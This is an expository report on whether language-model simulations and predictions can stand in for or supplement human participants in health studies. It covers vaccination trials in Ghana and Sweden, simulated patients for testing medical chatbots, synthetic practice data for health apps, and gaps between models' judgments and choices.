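Hullman and colleagues point out that the condition about training allows some leakage. A model may have been trained on reports of similar vaccination studies, provided its training data did not include the human answers used for the correction. Training on past studies might even improve its predictions, and the human answers would still remove any bias.

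### Predictions inside a randomized trial

Researchers can use a model's predictions in a trial without adding simulated participants. Before the trial, the model predicts each real participant's outcome from facts such as age and past vaccinations. The researchers then use these predictions to adjust for chance differences between the arms.

Suppose 34% of the message arm and 30% of the control arm get a flu vaccine. From the participants' background facts alone, the model had predicted 44% for the message arm and 43% for the control arm, so chance seems to have put slightly more willing people in the message arm. With the same standard deviations and correlation as before, the best weight is 0.39 × 0.46 / 0.25, or about 0.72. The adjusted effect is 4 − 0.72 × 1, or about 3.3 points.

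This use avoids most of the problems of simulating a whole experiment. Because the authority assigns the arms at random, the background predictions differ between arms only by chance, and the adjustment is zero on average however biased the model is. The model doesn't predict how anyone reacts to the message, so it doesn't matter whether the model would exaggerate the effect or simulate different people in each arm.

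If the message affects everyone similarly, the effective sample size grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports a case in which precision improved about as much as it would have with a sample nearly 50% larger. By this formula, that would require a correlation of about 0.58. Language models are appealing largely because they can use information, such as free text, that ordinary statistical methods cannot easily handle.

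Other methods also use the model's predictions of each participant's outcome in each arm. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) estimate an arm's average outcome by averaging the predictions for that arm over all participants in the trial, then adding the model's average error (actual minus predicted outcome) among participants assigned to that arm. The difference between the two arms' corrected averages is the estimated treatment effect. Any exaggeration by the model is part of the measured error, so the correction removes it.

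De Bartolomeis and colleagues calculate this estimate with several models, and once more with an ordinary regression fitted to the trial's own data. They then combine the results using the weights that give the lowest variance. If the language models are useless, nearly all the weight should go to the regression. On several randomized experiments, each cut down to 75 participants, the combination matched the precision of the standard estimate with up to 20% fewer people. It is guaranteed to do no worse than the regression only in large samples, and estimating several weights from 75 people adds error of the kind that Mani and colleagues describe.

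Validity matters particularly in medicine. De Bartolomeis and colleagues quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that methods for making trials more efficient should remain valid under about the same minimal assumptions as an unadjusted analysis. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) presents a related method, CALM, that first recalibrates the predictions against the trial data, with corrections that vary by type of participant. Its estimates also remain valid when the original predictions are biased.

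van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study trials in which researchers have predictions for every participant but observe the outcomes of only some. They derive several estimators that are unbiased even in small samples, including one with a separate weight for each arm, and work out when each improves precision. They also provide software that helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

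Whether predictions are worth buying can depend on how the budget is divided. Suppose an authority has $5,000 to estimate a vaccination rate, a survey answer costs $5 and a prediction costs 5 cents. It needs predictions for the people it surveys as well as for those it doesn't.

| Human answers | People with predictions only | Worth in human answers, correlation 0.39 | Worth in human answers, correlation 0.20 |
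|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 950 | 4,050 | 1,083 | 982 |
| 900 | 9,100 | 1,045 | 934 |

With a correlation of 0.39, spending $250 on predictions improves the estimate by about 8%, and spending $500 improves it by less. With a correlation of 0.20, spending either amount on predictions gives a worse estimate than spending the whole budget on human participants. Predictions would be more useful if they were cheaper or if human outcomes cost more to measure, for example if each outcome required a blood test.

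### Whether the human sample would be enough alone

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be "just as happy using human responses alone". That depends on how much a small gain in precision is worth. With a gain of 13%, the flu reminder trial would need about 1,860 people per arm instead of 2,100, plus predictions for another 5,580 per arm. Saving 480 participants could matter in a trial that pays for clinic visits, and Hullman and colleagues suggest that health interventions are a natural place for the method because the stakes are high and budgets limited. In a cheap online survey, the saving might not justify the extra analysis.

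In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested this directly on the three foreign-policy experiments they had simulated with GPT-4o. They repeatedly drew a random part of the human results, used it to correct the simulated effects on individuals, and compared the corrected effects with the full human results.

| Share of human results used for correction | Typical error of the effect |
|---|---|
| None (raw simulation) | 0.224 |
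| 25% | 0.112 |
| 50% | 0.065 |
| 75% | 0.038 |

Correcting the raw simulation with a quarter of the human results halved its error. Some of the improvement from using larger shares is automatic, because the benchmark includes the human results used for the correction. The pattern was the same for group decisions, but with more uncertainty.

The table makes the combination look much better than it is, because it does not show how well the same human results do alone. Zhu and colleagues made that comparison separately, using average errors. With 25% of the human results, the average error was about 0.086 for the human results alone, 0.085 for the combination with a tuned weight and 0.100 with full weight. The simulated participants barely improved the estimate at the tuned weight and made it worse at full weight. The tuned weights were small, typically 0.11 to 0.12, so the combined estimates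 already depended little on the model's predictions.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulated participants can correct for an unbalanced human sample, for instance one with too many young people. They drew 120,000 human samples that over-represented certain groups and added the simulated difference between the full population and each sample to the estimate. The adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction 53.9% of the time, little better than chance. It reduced the error in only 40.7% of the samples, because some adjustments in the right direction went too far. The average error was higher with the simulated participants than without them for every task and sample size.

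Using a model to fill in missing groups works only if it can predict which groups respond more strongly to a treatment, and GPT-4o apparently could not. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristic, such as whether ideology changed a treatment's effect. The human data showed six significant differences and the simulated data showed eleven, with none in common.

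## Two vaccination trials, in Ghana and Sweden

Most tests of simulated participants compare them with survey answers. The closest test on real health behaviour, published in December 2026, uses vaccination records. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Tommaso Batistoni, Raymond Duch and three colleagues at the universities of Oxford and Florence simulated the participants of two completed COVID-19 vaccination trials. The models they trained on a pilot, a small sample from the trial itself, came close to the real vaccination rate in most arms. But as far as the data can show, these models predicted the effects of payments and messages no better than a forecast of no effect.

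### The trials and their records

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* describes the Swedish trial, which recruited 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 from an online panel in mid-2021, as their age groups became eligible. The researchers randomly assigned them to six arms. One arm offered 200 kronor (about $24) for getting a first dose within 30 days. Three used nudges: a quiz about the vaccines, a request to write down arguments for vaccination, and a request to list four people who would benefit. A fifth arm received no reminders, and the other five, including the control arm, received two. Sweden's public health agency then matched participants to national records. In the control arm, 71.6% got a first dose within 30 days. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points, and none of the nudges had a statistically significant effect.

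Duch, Asiedu and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting*, randomised 310 villages in Ghana instead of individuals. In February 2022, they assigned each village one of four short videos: a placebo, a standard health message, an offer of 20 cedis (about $3) for getting vaccinated within six weeks, or the same offer of 60 cedis (about $10). A quarter of participants in the non-placebo villages saw the placebo instead. Right after the video, participants said whether they intended to get the vaccine. District health offices later checked their records and could confirm the vaccination status of 3,075 of the 5,900 participants.

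| Video | Intended to get the vaccine | Had a dose, according to records |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 71.0% | 28.4% |
| Health message | 72.5% | 21.6% |
| Low cash (20 cedis) | 81.7% | 40.7% |
| High cash (60 cedis) | 78.2% | 25.9% |

Both payments increased people's intention to get vaccinated, but only the smaller one increased vaccinations. Duch and colleagues suggest that the larger sum may have made the vaccine seem risky or low-quality.

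Neighbours in Ghana mostly did the same thing. The intraclass correlation was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means that people in the same village are no more alike than people in different villages and 1 means that everyone in a village does the same. A trial like this gives less information than its headcount suggests. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

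design effect = 1 + (people per village − 1) × intraclass correlation

With about 13 verified participants per village, the design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.64, or about 8.7. The 3,075 participants therefore gave about as much statistical precision as roughly 350 individually randomised people. The health message seems to have lowered vaccination by 6.8 points, but after accounting for clustering by village, the data are also consistent with a rise.

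### Five models and four kinds of training

Batistoni and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and four open-weight models: OLMo 2 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion. Each model received one prompt per participant, which described the trial, listed the person's questionnaire answers and included the text for their arm. The question was whether the person got the vaccine. The researchers divided the model's probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

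The researchers divided each trial at random into a pilot sample (20%), a labelled sample (20%) and a held-out sample (60%). In Sweden these contained 1,657, 1,657 and 4,972 people. In Ghana they assigned whole villages to samples, so no village was in two samples. They used the held-out sample to score the forecasts and the labelled sample to correct the predictions in a separate test of precision.

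The four open models went through each of these:

- **As released:** no further training.
- **Corpus-tuned:** fine-tuning on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys.
- **Pilot-tuned:** fine-tuning on the trial's own pilot.
- **Corpus then pilot:** fine-tuning on the other studies first and the pilot second.

The team used GPT-4o without fine-tuning it, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not disclose settings that other researchers would need to repeat the work. The team registered its models, prompts and measures before generating the predictions.

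The forecasts had to match the effects in the held-out sample. In Sweden, the payment raised vaccination in that sample by 4.7 percentage points, and the other four treatments changed it by between −2.1 and 0.8 points. In Ghana, the low cash offer raised it by 13.3 points and the high cash offer by 11.2, while the health message lowered it by 3.2. Only the Swedish payment and the low cash offer had effects distinguishable from zero. The high-cash effect came from an unlucky split of the villages. In the held-out high-cash villages, 41% of participants got the vaccine, compared with 26% in that arm of the whole trial. Adding the labelled villages reduces the effect to about zero.

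### Forecasts without pilot data

Without the pilot, forecasts of the treatment effects varied widely across models. The table shows their forecasts for the Swedish payment, in percentage points. The real effect was 4.7 points.

| Model | As released | Corpus-tuned | Pilot-tuned | Corpus then pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
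| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | – | – | – |

Training on other vaccination studies made the forecasts for the payment worse. For three of the four corpus-tuned models, the wording of the treatment explained 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2% in the human data. The training records could hardly have taught the models what a payment does, because they included observed behaviour for only two cash incentives. One raised vaccination by 1 point. The other appeared to lower it by 14 points because of a labelling error, which the researchers found after the runs and disclosed.

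The simulated vaccination rates were also far from the real ones. The released open models missed by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. GPT-4o missed by 10 to 16 points in Sweden and by 47 to 72 in Ghana. The corpus-tuned models moved towards 30%, the average rate in their training records, whatever country the prompt named. That is close to Ghana's real rate but less than half of Sweden's, so this tendency made the models look accurate in Ghana but not in Sweden.

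In the Swedish trial, the released OLMo 2 7B predicted effects more accurately than any other released model, but its predicted vaccination rates were among the least accurate. It predicted that about 2% of people would get the vaccine in every arm, so its predicted effects were close to zero, as were most of the real ones.

### Copying the pilot, including its noise

Fine-tuning on the pilot brought the forecast rates close to the human rates. The researchers repeatedly resampled the held-out outcomes to measure how much the human rate varied by chance, and counted a forecast as close enough if it fell within that range. In each trial, more than 80% of the rates from models trained on the pilot did so. But the pilot's own rates, used as a forecast without a model, also fell within the range in 83% of the Swedish arms and 75% of the Ghanaian ones.

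The forecast effects came from the pilot data, as the Swedish payment shows. In the pilot, vaccination was 1.6 points higher in the payment arm than in the control arm, or 2.6 points higher after adjusting for background facts. The pilot-tuned models forecast an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. The pilot's figure was too low, but chance can easily explain that. The pilot had only about 225 people in the payment arm and 555 in the control arm, so the difference in vaccination rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

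The Ghana pilot had ten or eleven villages per arm. By the design-effect formula, its 623 participants gave only about as much statistical precision as 60 people randomised individually. The estimated effect was 22.4 points for low cash and −6.9 points for high cash.

The pilot-tuned models reproduced these effects in the pilot villages but hardly at all elsewhere, because they had learned them through the village names in the prompt. Suppose nearly everyone in one low-cash village got the vaccine because a nurse happened to visit. A model can learn that people in that village get vaccinated and predict its other residents well, without learning anything about cash. Village identity explained 96% to 99% of the variation in the pilot-tuned predictions. In the held-out villages, the forecast effect of low cash shrank to between 1.8 and 6.6 points.

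Batistoni and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary regressions fitted to the same training records, on effects, rates and individual predictions. The language model was more accurate in one of the 72 comparisons and the regression in 26, with no clear difference in the other 45.

Earlier studies of training models on pilot data had looked more promising, partly because they measured different things. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a tenth of each study's participants, which raised its accuracy on the remaining participants from 71% to 75%. Larger pilots added little accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the model's estimates of treatment effects improved.

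Wang and colleagues did look beyond the answers themselves in their experiment on robbers and guarded beaches. Training GPT-4.1 on about 30 people increased the number of different combinations of beliefs in its answers from 19 to 374, compared with 340 among the human participants. Yet that model recovered none of the 13 significant relationships in the human data. Training on people from four of the eight treatment groups recovered nine or ten, so a pilot that leaves out some arms may be a particularly poor guide. As Li and Ji found with climate messages, realistic answers are weak evidence of accurate effects.

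### Why a forecast of no effect was hard to beat

Batistoni and colleagues summarise the accuracy of each set of forecasts with the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. If a forecaster predicts zero for every treatment, each miss is the same size as the real effect. The effects in Sweden were 4.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and −2.1 points. Their squares average 5.5, so the root-mean-square error is 2.3 points.

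| Forecast | Error in Sweden (points) | Error in Ghana (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Released open models | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Corpus-tuned models | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Pilot-tuned models | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Corpus-then-pilot models | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect for any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |

A forecast of no effect adds no random error. When four of five real effects are close to zero, a model that guesses a few points up or down for each of them is less accurate than that forecast on all four. It can be more accurate overall only if its prediction for the payment is good enough to offset those errors.

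The human results are also noisy. Resampling the held-out people shows that chance can produce an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, even for a forecaster who knew the true effects. Every model trained on the pilot had an error within those limits, and so did the forecast of no effect. Trials of this size therefore cannot show whether any of the models had learned what the treatments do.

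This also explains an odd result in Ghana. The corpus-then-pilot models had lower errors than the pilot itself because they moved its exaggerated effects towards zero. A regression that combined the corpus and the pilot did about as well, within the limits of chance.

### Predicting who gets the vaccine

The Swedish questionnaire included four questions about attitudes to vaccination. With these in the prompt, the pilot-tuned models could partly predict who would get the vaccine. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 15% to 17% lower than that of a forecast that gave everyone their arm's average rate.

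At a vaccination rate of 72%, forecasting the average rate for everyone scores 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. The models' probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, and varying them between people reduced the score by 0.03 to 0.04. A logistic regression on the four attitude questions, fitted to the same pilot, performed equally well.

The other combinations showed almost no such skill. In Sweden, training on the corpus before the pilot eliminated it. In Ghana, the questionnaire covered mainly demographic facts, which do little to predict which villages get vaccinated.

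Three of the four open models also predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education and employment. Batistoni and colleagues find these links largely absent from the human data and suspect the models of stereotyping. But the original Swedish report describes higher uptake among people with degrees, jobs and higher incomes, so in Sweden the models may have exaggerated a real pattern.

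The pilot-tuned models could give the best predictions for individual Swedes and still miss the effect of the payment, because a 5-point effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002.

### Gains in precision

The researchers also used a form of prediction-powered inference to test whether the predictions could make the trials' estimates more precise. They treated the held-out people's outcomes as unknown and combined predictions of those outcomes with the real outcomes of the labelled sample.

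In Sweden, the pilot-tuned models made the estimates as precise as a labelled sample 6% to 15% larger, equivalent to about 250 extra participants in the best case. GPT-4o gained 6% to 11% without tuning. The rates it predicted were inaccurate, but it ranked people fairly well and the correction removed the rest of the error. The regression on four attitude questions gained 9% to 15%, and was within 3 percentage points of the best model in every arm. The size of each gain depended almost entirely on the correlation between predictions and outcomes, regardless of how the predictions were made.

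The average gain from the pilot-tuned models was 10% when the researchers used the models' probabilities. It fell to 2% when they replaced each probability with a yes or no drawn at random according to that probability, which is how a simulated participant would answer.

Training the pilot-tuned models also took 1,657 real outcomes, for a gain equivalent to at most 250 more. The pilot came from the same trial as the labelled sample, so adding those people to the human estimate would have doubled that sample. Ye (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, proposes a rule for splitting scarce human data between fine-tuning and correction, and reports large gains over using either step alone. Ye also argues that a model whose predictions will be corrected should not be trained simply to minimise average squared error, because part of that error may be the same for everyone and the correction removes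 that part anyway.

In Ghana, no model produced a gain distinguishable from zero. The labelled sample covered only 45 villages, and 3 of the 81 people in its high-cash arm had received the vaccine.

### Measuring in more villages

Changing the sampling plan would have helped the Ghanaian trial far more than any model. The labelled sample came entirely from 45 villages and included no outcomes from the other 137. When Batistoni and colleagues recalculated the results with the same number of people spread across 134 villages, the standard error of the human estimates fell by 31% to 41%. Sampling whole villages would have required about 2.7 times as many people to achieve the same reduction.

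The design-effect formula gives nearly the same answer. With 373 people in 45 villages, there are about 8.3 per village and the design effect is 5.7, so the sample is equivalent to about 66 independent people. With the same 373 people in 134 villages, there are about 2.8 per village and the design effect is 2.1, so the sample is equivalent to about 174, or 2.6 times as many.

Surveying more villages usually adds travel costs, but this trial took its outcomes from health office records, so checking a few people in every village might have cost little more than checking many people in a few villages.

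### Two good forecasts that may be memories

Two forecasts made without pilot data look accurate. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, the same as in the published paper. Qwen3 32B came within 2.0 points of the Ghanaian effects on average as released, and within 1.1 after training on the corpus. Of the 34 combinations of trial, model and training, only Qwen3 32B on the Ghanaian trial, trained on the corpus and then the pilot, got the direction and statistical significance of every effect right.

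Both models finished training after the trials' results came out, so the papers may have been in their training data, which nobody outside the companies can search. The evidence that the models recalled the results is mixed. GPT-4o forecast that listing people who would benefit would raise vaccination by 5.7 points, while the published estimate was 1.4 points and not statistically significant.

As released, Qwen3 32B forecast effects of 11.2 points for low cash and 9.5 for high cash. The paper also found, surprisingly, that the smaller payment had the larger effect. The high-cash forecast is closer to the paper's results for vaccination intentions, which rose by 10.7 points with low cash and 7.2 with high cash, than to its results for actual vaccinations, on which high cash had no significant effect. The model could have produced these forecasts from a vague memory of the paper or from a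 general association between cash and vaccination.

The Ghanaian match also depends on how the researchers define the benchmark. When they included all the held-out people and dropped a measure of social networks that many had not answered, the effect of low cash fell from 13.3 to 9.6 points and was no longer significant. Qwen3 then no longer had a perfect record.

OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish paper's results, even though the paper is in its published training data. A model therefore does not necessarily recall a study it was trained on.

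### Limits of the test

The evidence comes from two trials of how payments and short messages affect one behaviour, vaccination against COVID-19. The researchers tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They did not test 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra, which forecast treatment effects more accurately than older models in Vivalt's study. They also switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning and used only chat versions of the models, although Binz and colleagues found that base models predict human choices slightly better.

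The prompts also contained little that a regression could not use. They described each person through answers that fit in a table, but a language model's main advantage over a regression is that it can read text. Batistoni and colleagues suggest giving the models interviews, open-ended answers and descriptions of each village. These might help the models predict who is likely to get vaccinated, but not the effect of a payment. To predict that effect, the team proposes training on a collection of past interventions, with the size, setting and measured effect of each.

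## Simulated patients and users of health apps

Developers use simulated patients and app users to test health services before real people rely on them. Many of these services depend on what people do over a whole conversation or over months, such as which symptoms they mention to a chatbot or whether they still open a stop-smoking app in the tenth week. Simulated patients are usually easier to help than real ones, so a service can do well in these tests and then fail with the public.

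### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, running the same test on real and simulated people. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios each. Each scenario described symptoms, such as a persistent headache, mixed with details about lifestyle and medical history that might not matter. Participants chose a healthcare service, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

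The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms. Three arms discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that can search the internet. Participants in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website they trusted.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient, whichever model gave the advice. The researchers gave it the scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, assess its symptoms with the help of an AI model, use plain language and invent no new symptoms. They ran ten conversations for each scenario with each model, 300 in all.

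| | Chose the right service | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Real participant using a model | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

Simulated patients outscored real ones by at least 13 percentage points on choosing the right service and at least 26 on naming a relevant condition. The simulation also had no control arm, so it could not have shown the study's main result, which was that people who used a chatbot chose the right service no more often than the control arm did and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

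Inflated scores could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people would struggle with. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting real accuracy from simulated accuracy across the ten scenarios. For the choice of service, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, all with wide margins of error. Where simulated patients did 10 points better, real ones did only 2 or 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated accuracy did not help predict real accuracy.

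One reason for the weak link is that simulated patients given the same scenario nearly always made the same choice. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Real groups are seldom so uniform, and this difference alone makes the slope small.

### Why simulated patients are easier to help

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of the 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. GPT-4o, by contrast, had the whole scenario in its prompt whenever it wrote a message, and nothing in the prompt told it to forget a symptom, feel embarrassed about it or think it too minor to mention. It has also learned from medical writing which details matter. Telling it to have no medical knowledge probably removes little of this,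 because models cannot fully ignore what they know when told to.

The human participants were also reading about symptoms rather than experiencing them, and the researchers note that the scenarios lacked the urgency and stress of being ill. Real patients have to put a sensation into words themselves and may well leave out more.

Missing symptoms explain only part of the failure. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the human conversations, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. But fewer than 34.5% of participants then named one, so the larger drop came after the chatbots made their suggestions. They suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. GPT-4o can use its medical knowledge to choose among such suggestions, so making simulated patients say less would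 not be enough to make them realistic.

Researchers have tried to make simulated patients less forthcoming. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared the last reply in 41 simulated consultations with a vaguer version. They preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, though they often disagreed. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise to the way simulated patients communicate. This cut the diagnostic accuracy of Meditron-70B, an open medical model, from 78.4% to 62.8%, and that of the smaller BioMistral-7B from 64.2% to 41.8%. A chatbot's score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the researcher makes the patient, and researchers need real conversations to judge how much difficulty is realistic.

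The same fault appears outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users cooperated too much and showed no realistic frustration, so the tested systems succeeded more often than they did with real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which used about 1,000 real conversations, also concludes that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. It warns against judging realism one conversation at a time, because each can look natural even when the whole set differs from real users' conversations.

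### Patients who have every symptom

Simulated patients also help train doctors and therapists. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the simulated patients' most common problems. *The Average Patient* (2026) measured the lack of variety in 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by having them fill in psychiatric questionnaires.

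One of these, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Two people can reach a total of 18 in very different ways:

| Invented patient | Answers to the nine questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 0 | 18 |
| Simulated | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18 |

Across eight questionnaires, real people with the same total score varied 1.5 to 11 times more than simulated patients did. Among real respondents with totals from 15 to 24 on a depression questionnaire, between 10% and 15% of answers were "not at all", compared with at most 4.5% for the models. A trainee who meets only simulated patients may never learn that some severely depressed people sleep well. The models also exaggerated severity. When the prompt described a mildly depressed patient, the median total was 12, which counts as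 moderate.

The models did worse than people who were faking. In a separate study of symptoms after an injury, researchers asked 39 uninjured students to fake an injury to get a tuition discount. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while the models did so at most 37% as often.

If every simulated patient has nearly every symptom, a test of an AI system that assesses patients cannot show whether the system notices that a symptom is absent. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Better prompts, larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped but did not remove the problem. According to *PSI-Bench* (2026), simulated therapy patients may also get better too quickly, which makes the therapist being tested look more effective.

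### Practice data for a health app

Some health apps use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes the user's state, chooses an action, receives a reward that measures how well the action worked, and observes the user's next state. Over many steps, it learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state. A stop-smoking app might learn to offer a call from a coach only to users who have lost confidence. Until then, it will often choose badly, and real smokers will get worse help as a result.

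In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could supply the early practice data. They compared its predictions with data from four earlier studies.

| Study | What the app chose | Reward | Real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion to prepare for quitting smoking | One of four persuasive strategies, or none | Effort the user put into the activity | 2,366 |
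| Activities for quitting smoking | One of 53 activities | Gain in skills for quitting | 1,710 |
| Human feedback for quitting smoking | Whether to send a message from a person | Effort the user put into the activity | 2,326 |
| Challenges for mental well-being | One of four kinds of coping challenge | Completing the challenge, with a bonus for variety | 5,199 |

For the feedback study, for example, a prompt described a user who thought preparing to quit was not very important, felt confident and did not much want feedback, but received it anyway. The model predicted how much effort the user would make and, in response to a separate prompt, how the three attitudes would change. Albers and colleagues used five open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and worded each prompt in ten ways.

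They trained each policy on 500 generated samples per action and tested it on simulated users built from the real data. Every policy beat the lowest baseline, which was random choice in two studies and the worst possible policy in the other two. Only Llama 3.3 70B's policy in the feedback study, where the app had only two actions, came close to the best policy learned from real data. In the well-being study, the same model's policy was the only one to beat a policy that ignored how users react.

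The researchers also asked people to make the same predictions, and the best models did about as well. Albers and colleagues conclude that the remaining error comes from the difference between imagining a behaviour and carrying it out, which would affect any forecaster. The descriptions also contained very little detail, and some of the human raters said they needed to know more about the user.

Between 40 and 200 real samples per action were enough to outperform any number of predictions from models or people. For the two actions in the feedback study, that means 80 to 400 user responses. Generating more than about 200 samples per action hardly improved the models' estimates, because the remaining error was bias. The generated data are therefore most useful before an app has its first users. Adding five or ten real responses per action to the prompt generally improved predictions of how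 users' attitudes would change, but not predictions of their effort.

### A step counter that explains itself

A simulation can also rely less on a language model. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) uses ordinary formulas to determine how many steps a simulated person walks after an app sends a general message, a message tailored to the person's situation, or nothing. The formulas include habituation (the tendency to respond less to repeated messages) and the risk that the person stops taking part.

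Karine and Marlin gave their simulated users a hidden variable for whether the person can walk. If someone who cannot walk has a probability *p* of still being unable to walk at the next time step, the average spell lasts 1 / (1 − *p*) time steps, so *p* = 0.9 gives an average of ten. A language model then writes what the person might report that morning, such as "I twisted my ankle" or "I can't find my shoes". Another model reads this text and can stop the app from sending a message that makes no sense. In simulations with periods when people could not walk, they walked more overall with this veto than with the same learning program without it.

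The text lets researchers test a feature that they could not test with a step count alone, but the test is easy because the simulated person's reports come directly from the hidden variable. A real person with a sprained ankle may write "fine" or stop replying.

### Precautions in a pandemic

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to simulate how Beijing residents protected themselves from COVID-19. Two surveys, in December 2020 and August 2021, had asked residents about 11 precautions, such as wearing a mask in lifts, disinfecting drains and avoiding frozen food. The prompt included each resident's demographics and survey answers about perceived risk, along with the state of the epidemic and local control measures. The model estimated how likely the resident was to take each precaution.

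Without examples, the simulated answers passed the researchers' test for eight of the 11 precautions in 2020. When the prompt included a third of the real answers, nine passed. When the 2020 answers were used as examples for 2021, seven passed under all three levels of control measures, but both kinds of mask-wearing failed. Chen and colleagues call eight out of 11 a predictive accuracy of 72.7%, but this is the share of precautions that passed, not the share of people whose behaviour the model predicted correctly.

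The test was also lenient. A precaution passed unless the simulated and real distributions differed with a p-value below 0.001. With 120 simulated and 120 real people, a precaution could pass even if the shares answering at or below some point on the scale differed by about 25 percentage points. With 40 of each, the limit is about 44 points. A small sample therefore makes a simulation more likely to pass.

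To simulate change over time, the researchers had the model update each person's perceived risk from 2020 to 2021 and then predict their behaviour. The two surveys had questioned different people, so the researchers matched 120 pairs by age, gender, education and occupation. The "change" in each pair is therefore a difference between two people with similar profiles.

Chen and colleagues then simulated the end of China's strict controls in December 2022, along with 120 combinations of infectiousness, death rate and control measures. In the simulation, avoidance of frozen food kept falling while drain disinfection rose, and strict controls sometimes made people less careful. They explain these results by habit and a sense of security, based on the reasons the model wrote for its estimates. No survey covers these scenarios, so the results are hypotheses about Beijing residents. The model's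 written reasons are not evidence of anyone's motives.

### Who should get the kidney

A model can match people's judgments but not their choices. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) replaced the participants in an earlier study of kidney transplants with 12 models. In the study's scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Seven models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 19 set-ups in total.

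People and models gave the patient with the harmful habit almost the same average rating for responsibility for it, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. When participants decided who should get the kidney in a related scenario, 67.6% of people chose the patient without the habit. The models chose that patient in only 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% without, and mostly left the decision to chance. They also rated taking the habit into account as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7).

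A team that checked only the responsibility ratings would have accepted the models, then underestimated the share of people who choose the healthier-living patient by 43 to 58 percentage points. Rewording the random option or asking about the kidney on its own did not change the pattern. Reasoning generally brought the ratings closer to people's but, if anything, moved the choices further away. The exceptions did not match people either. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, while GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

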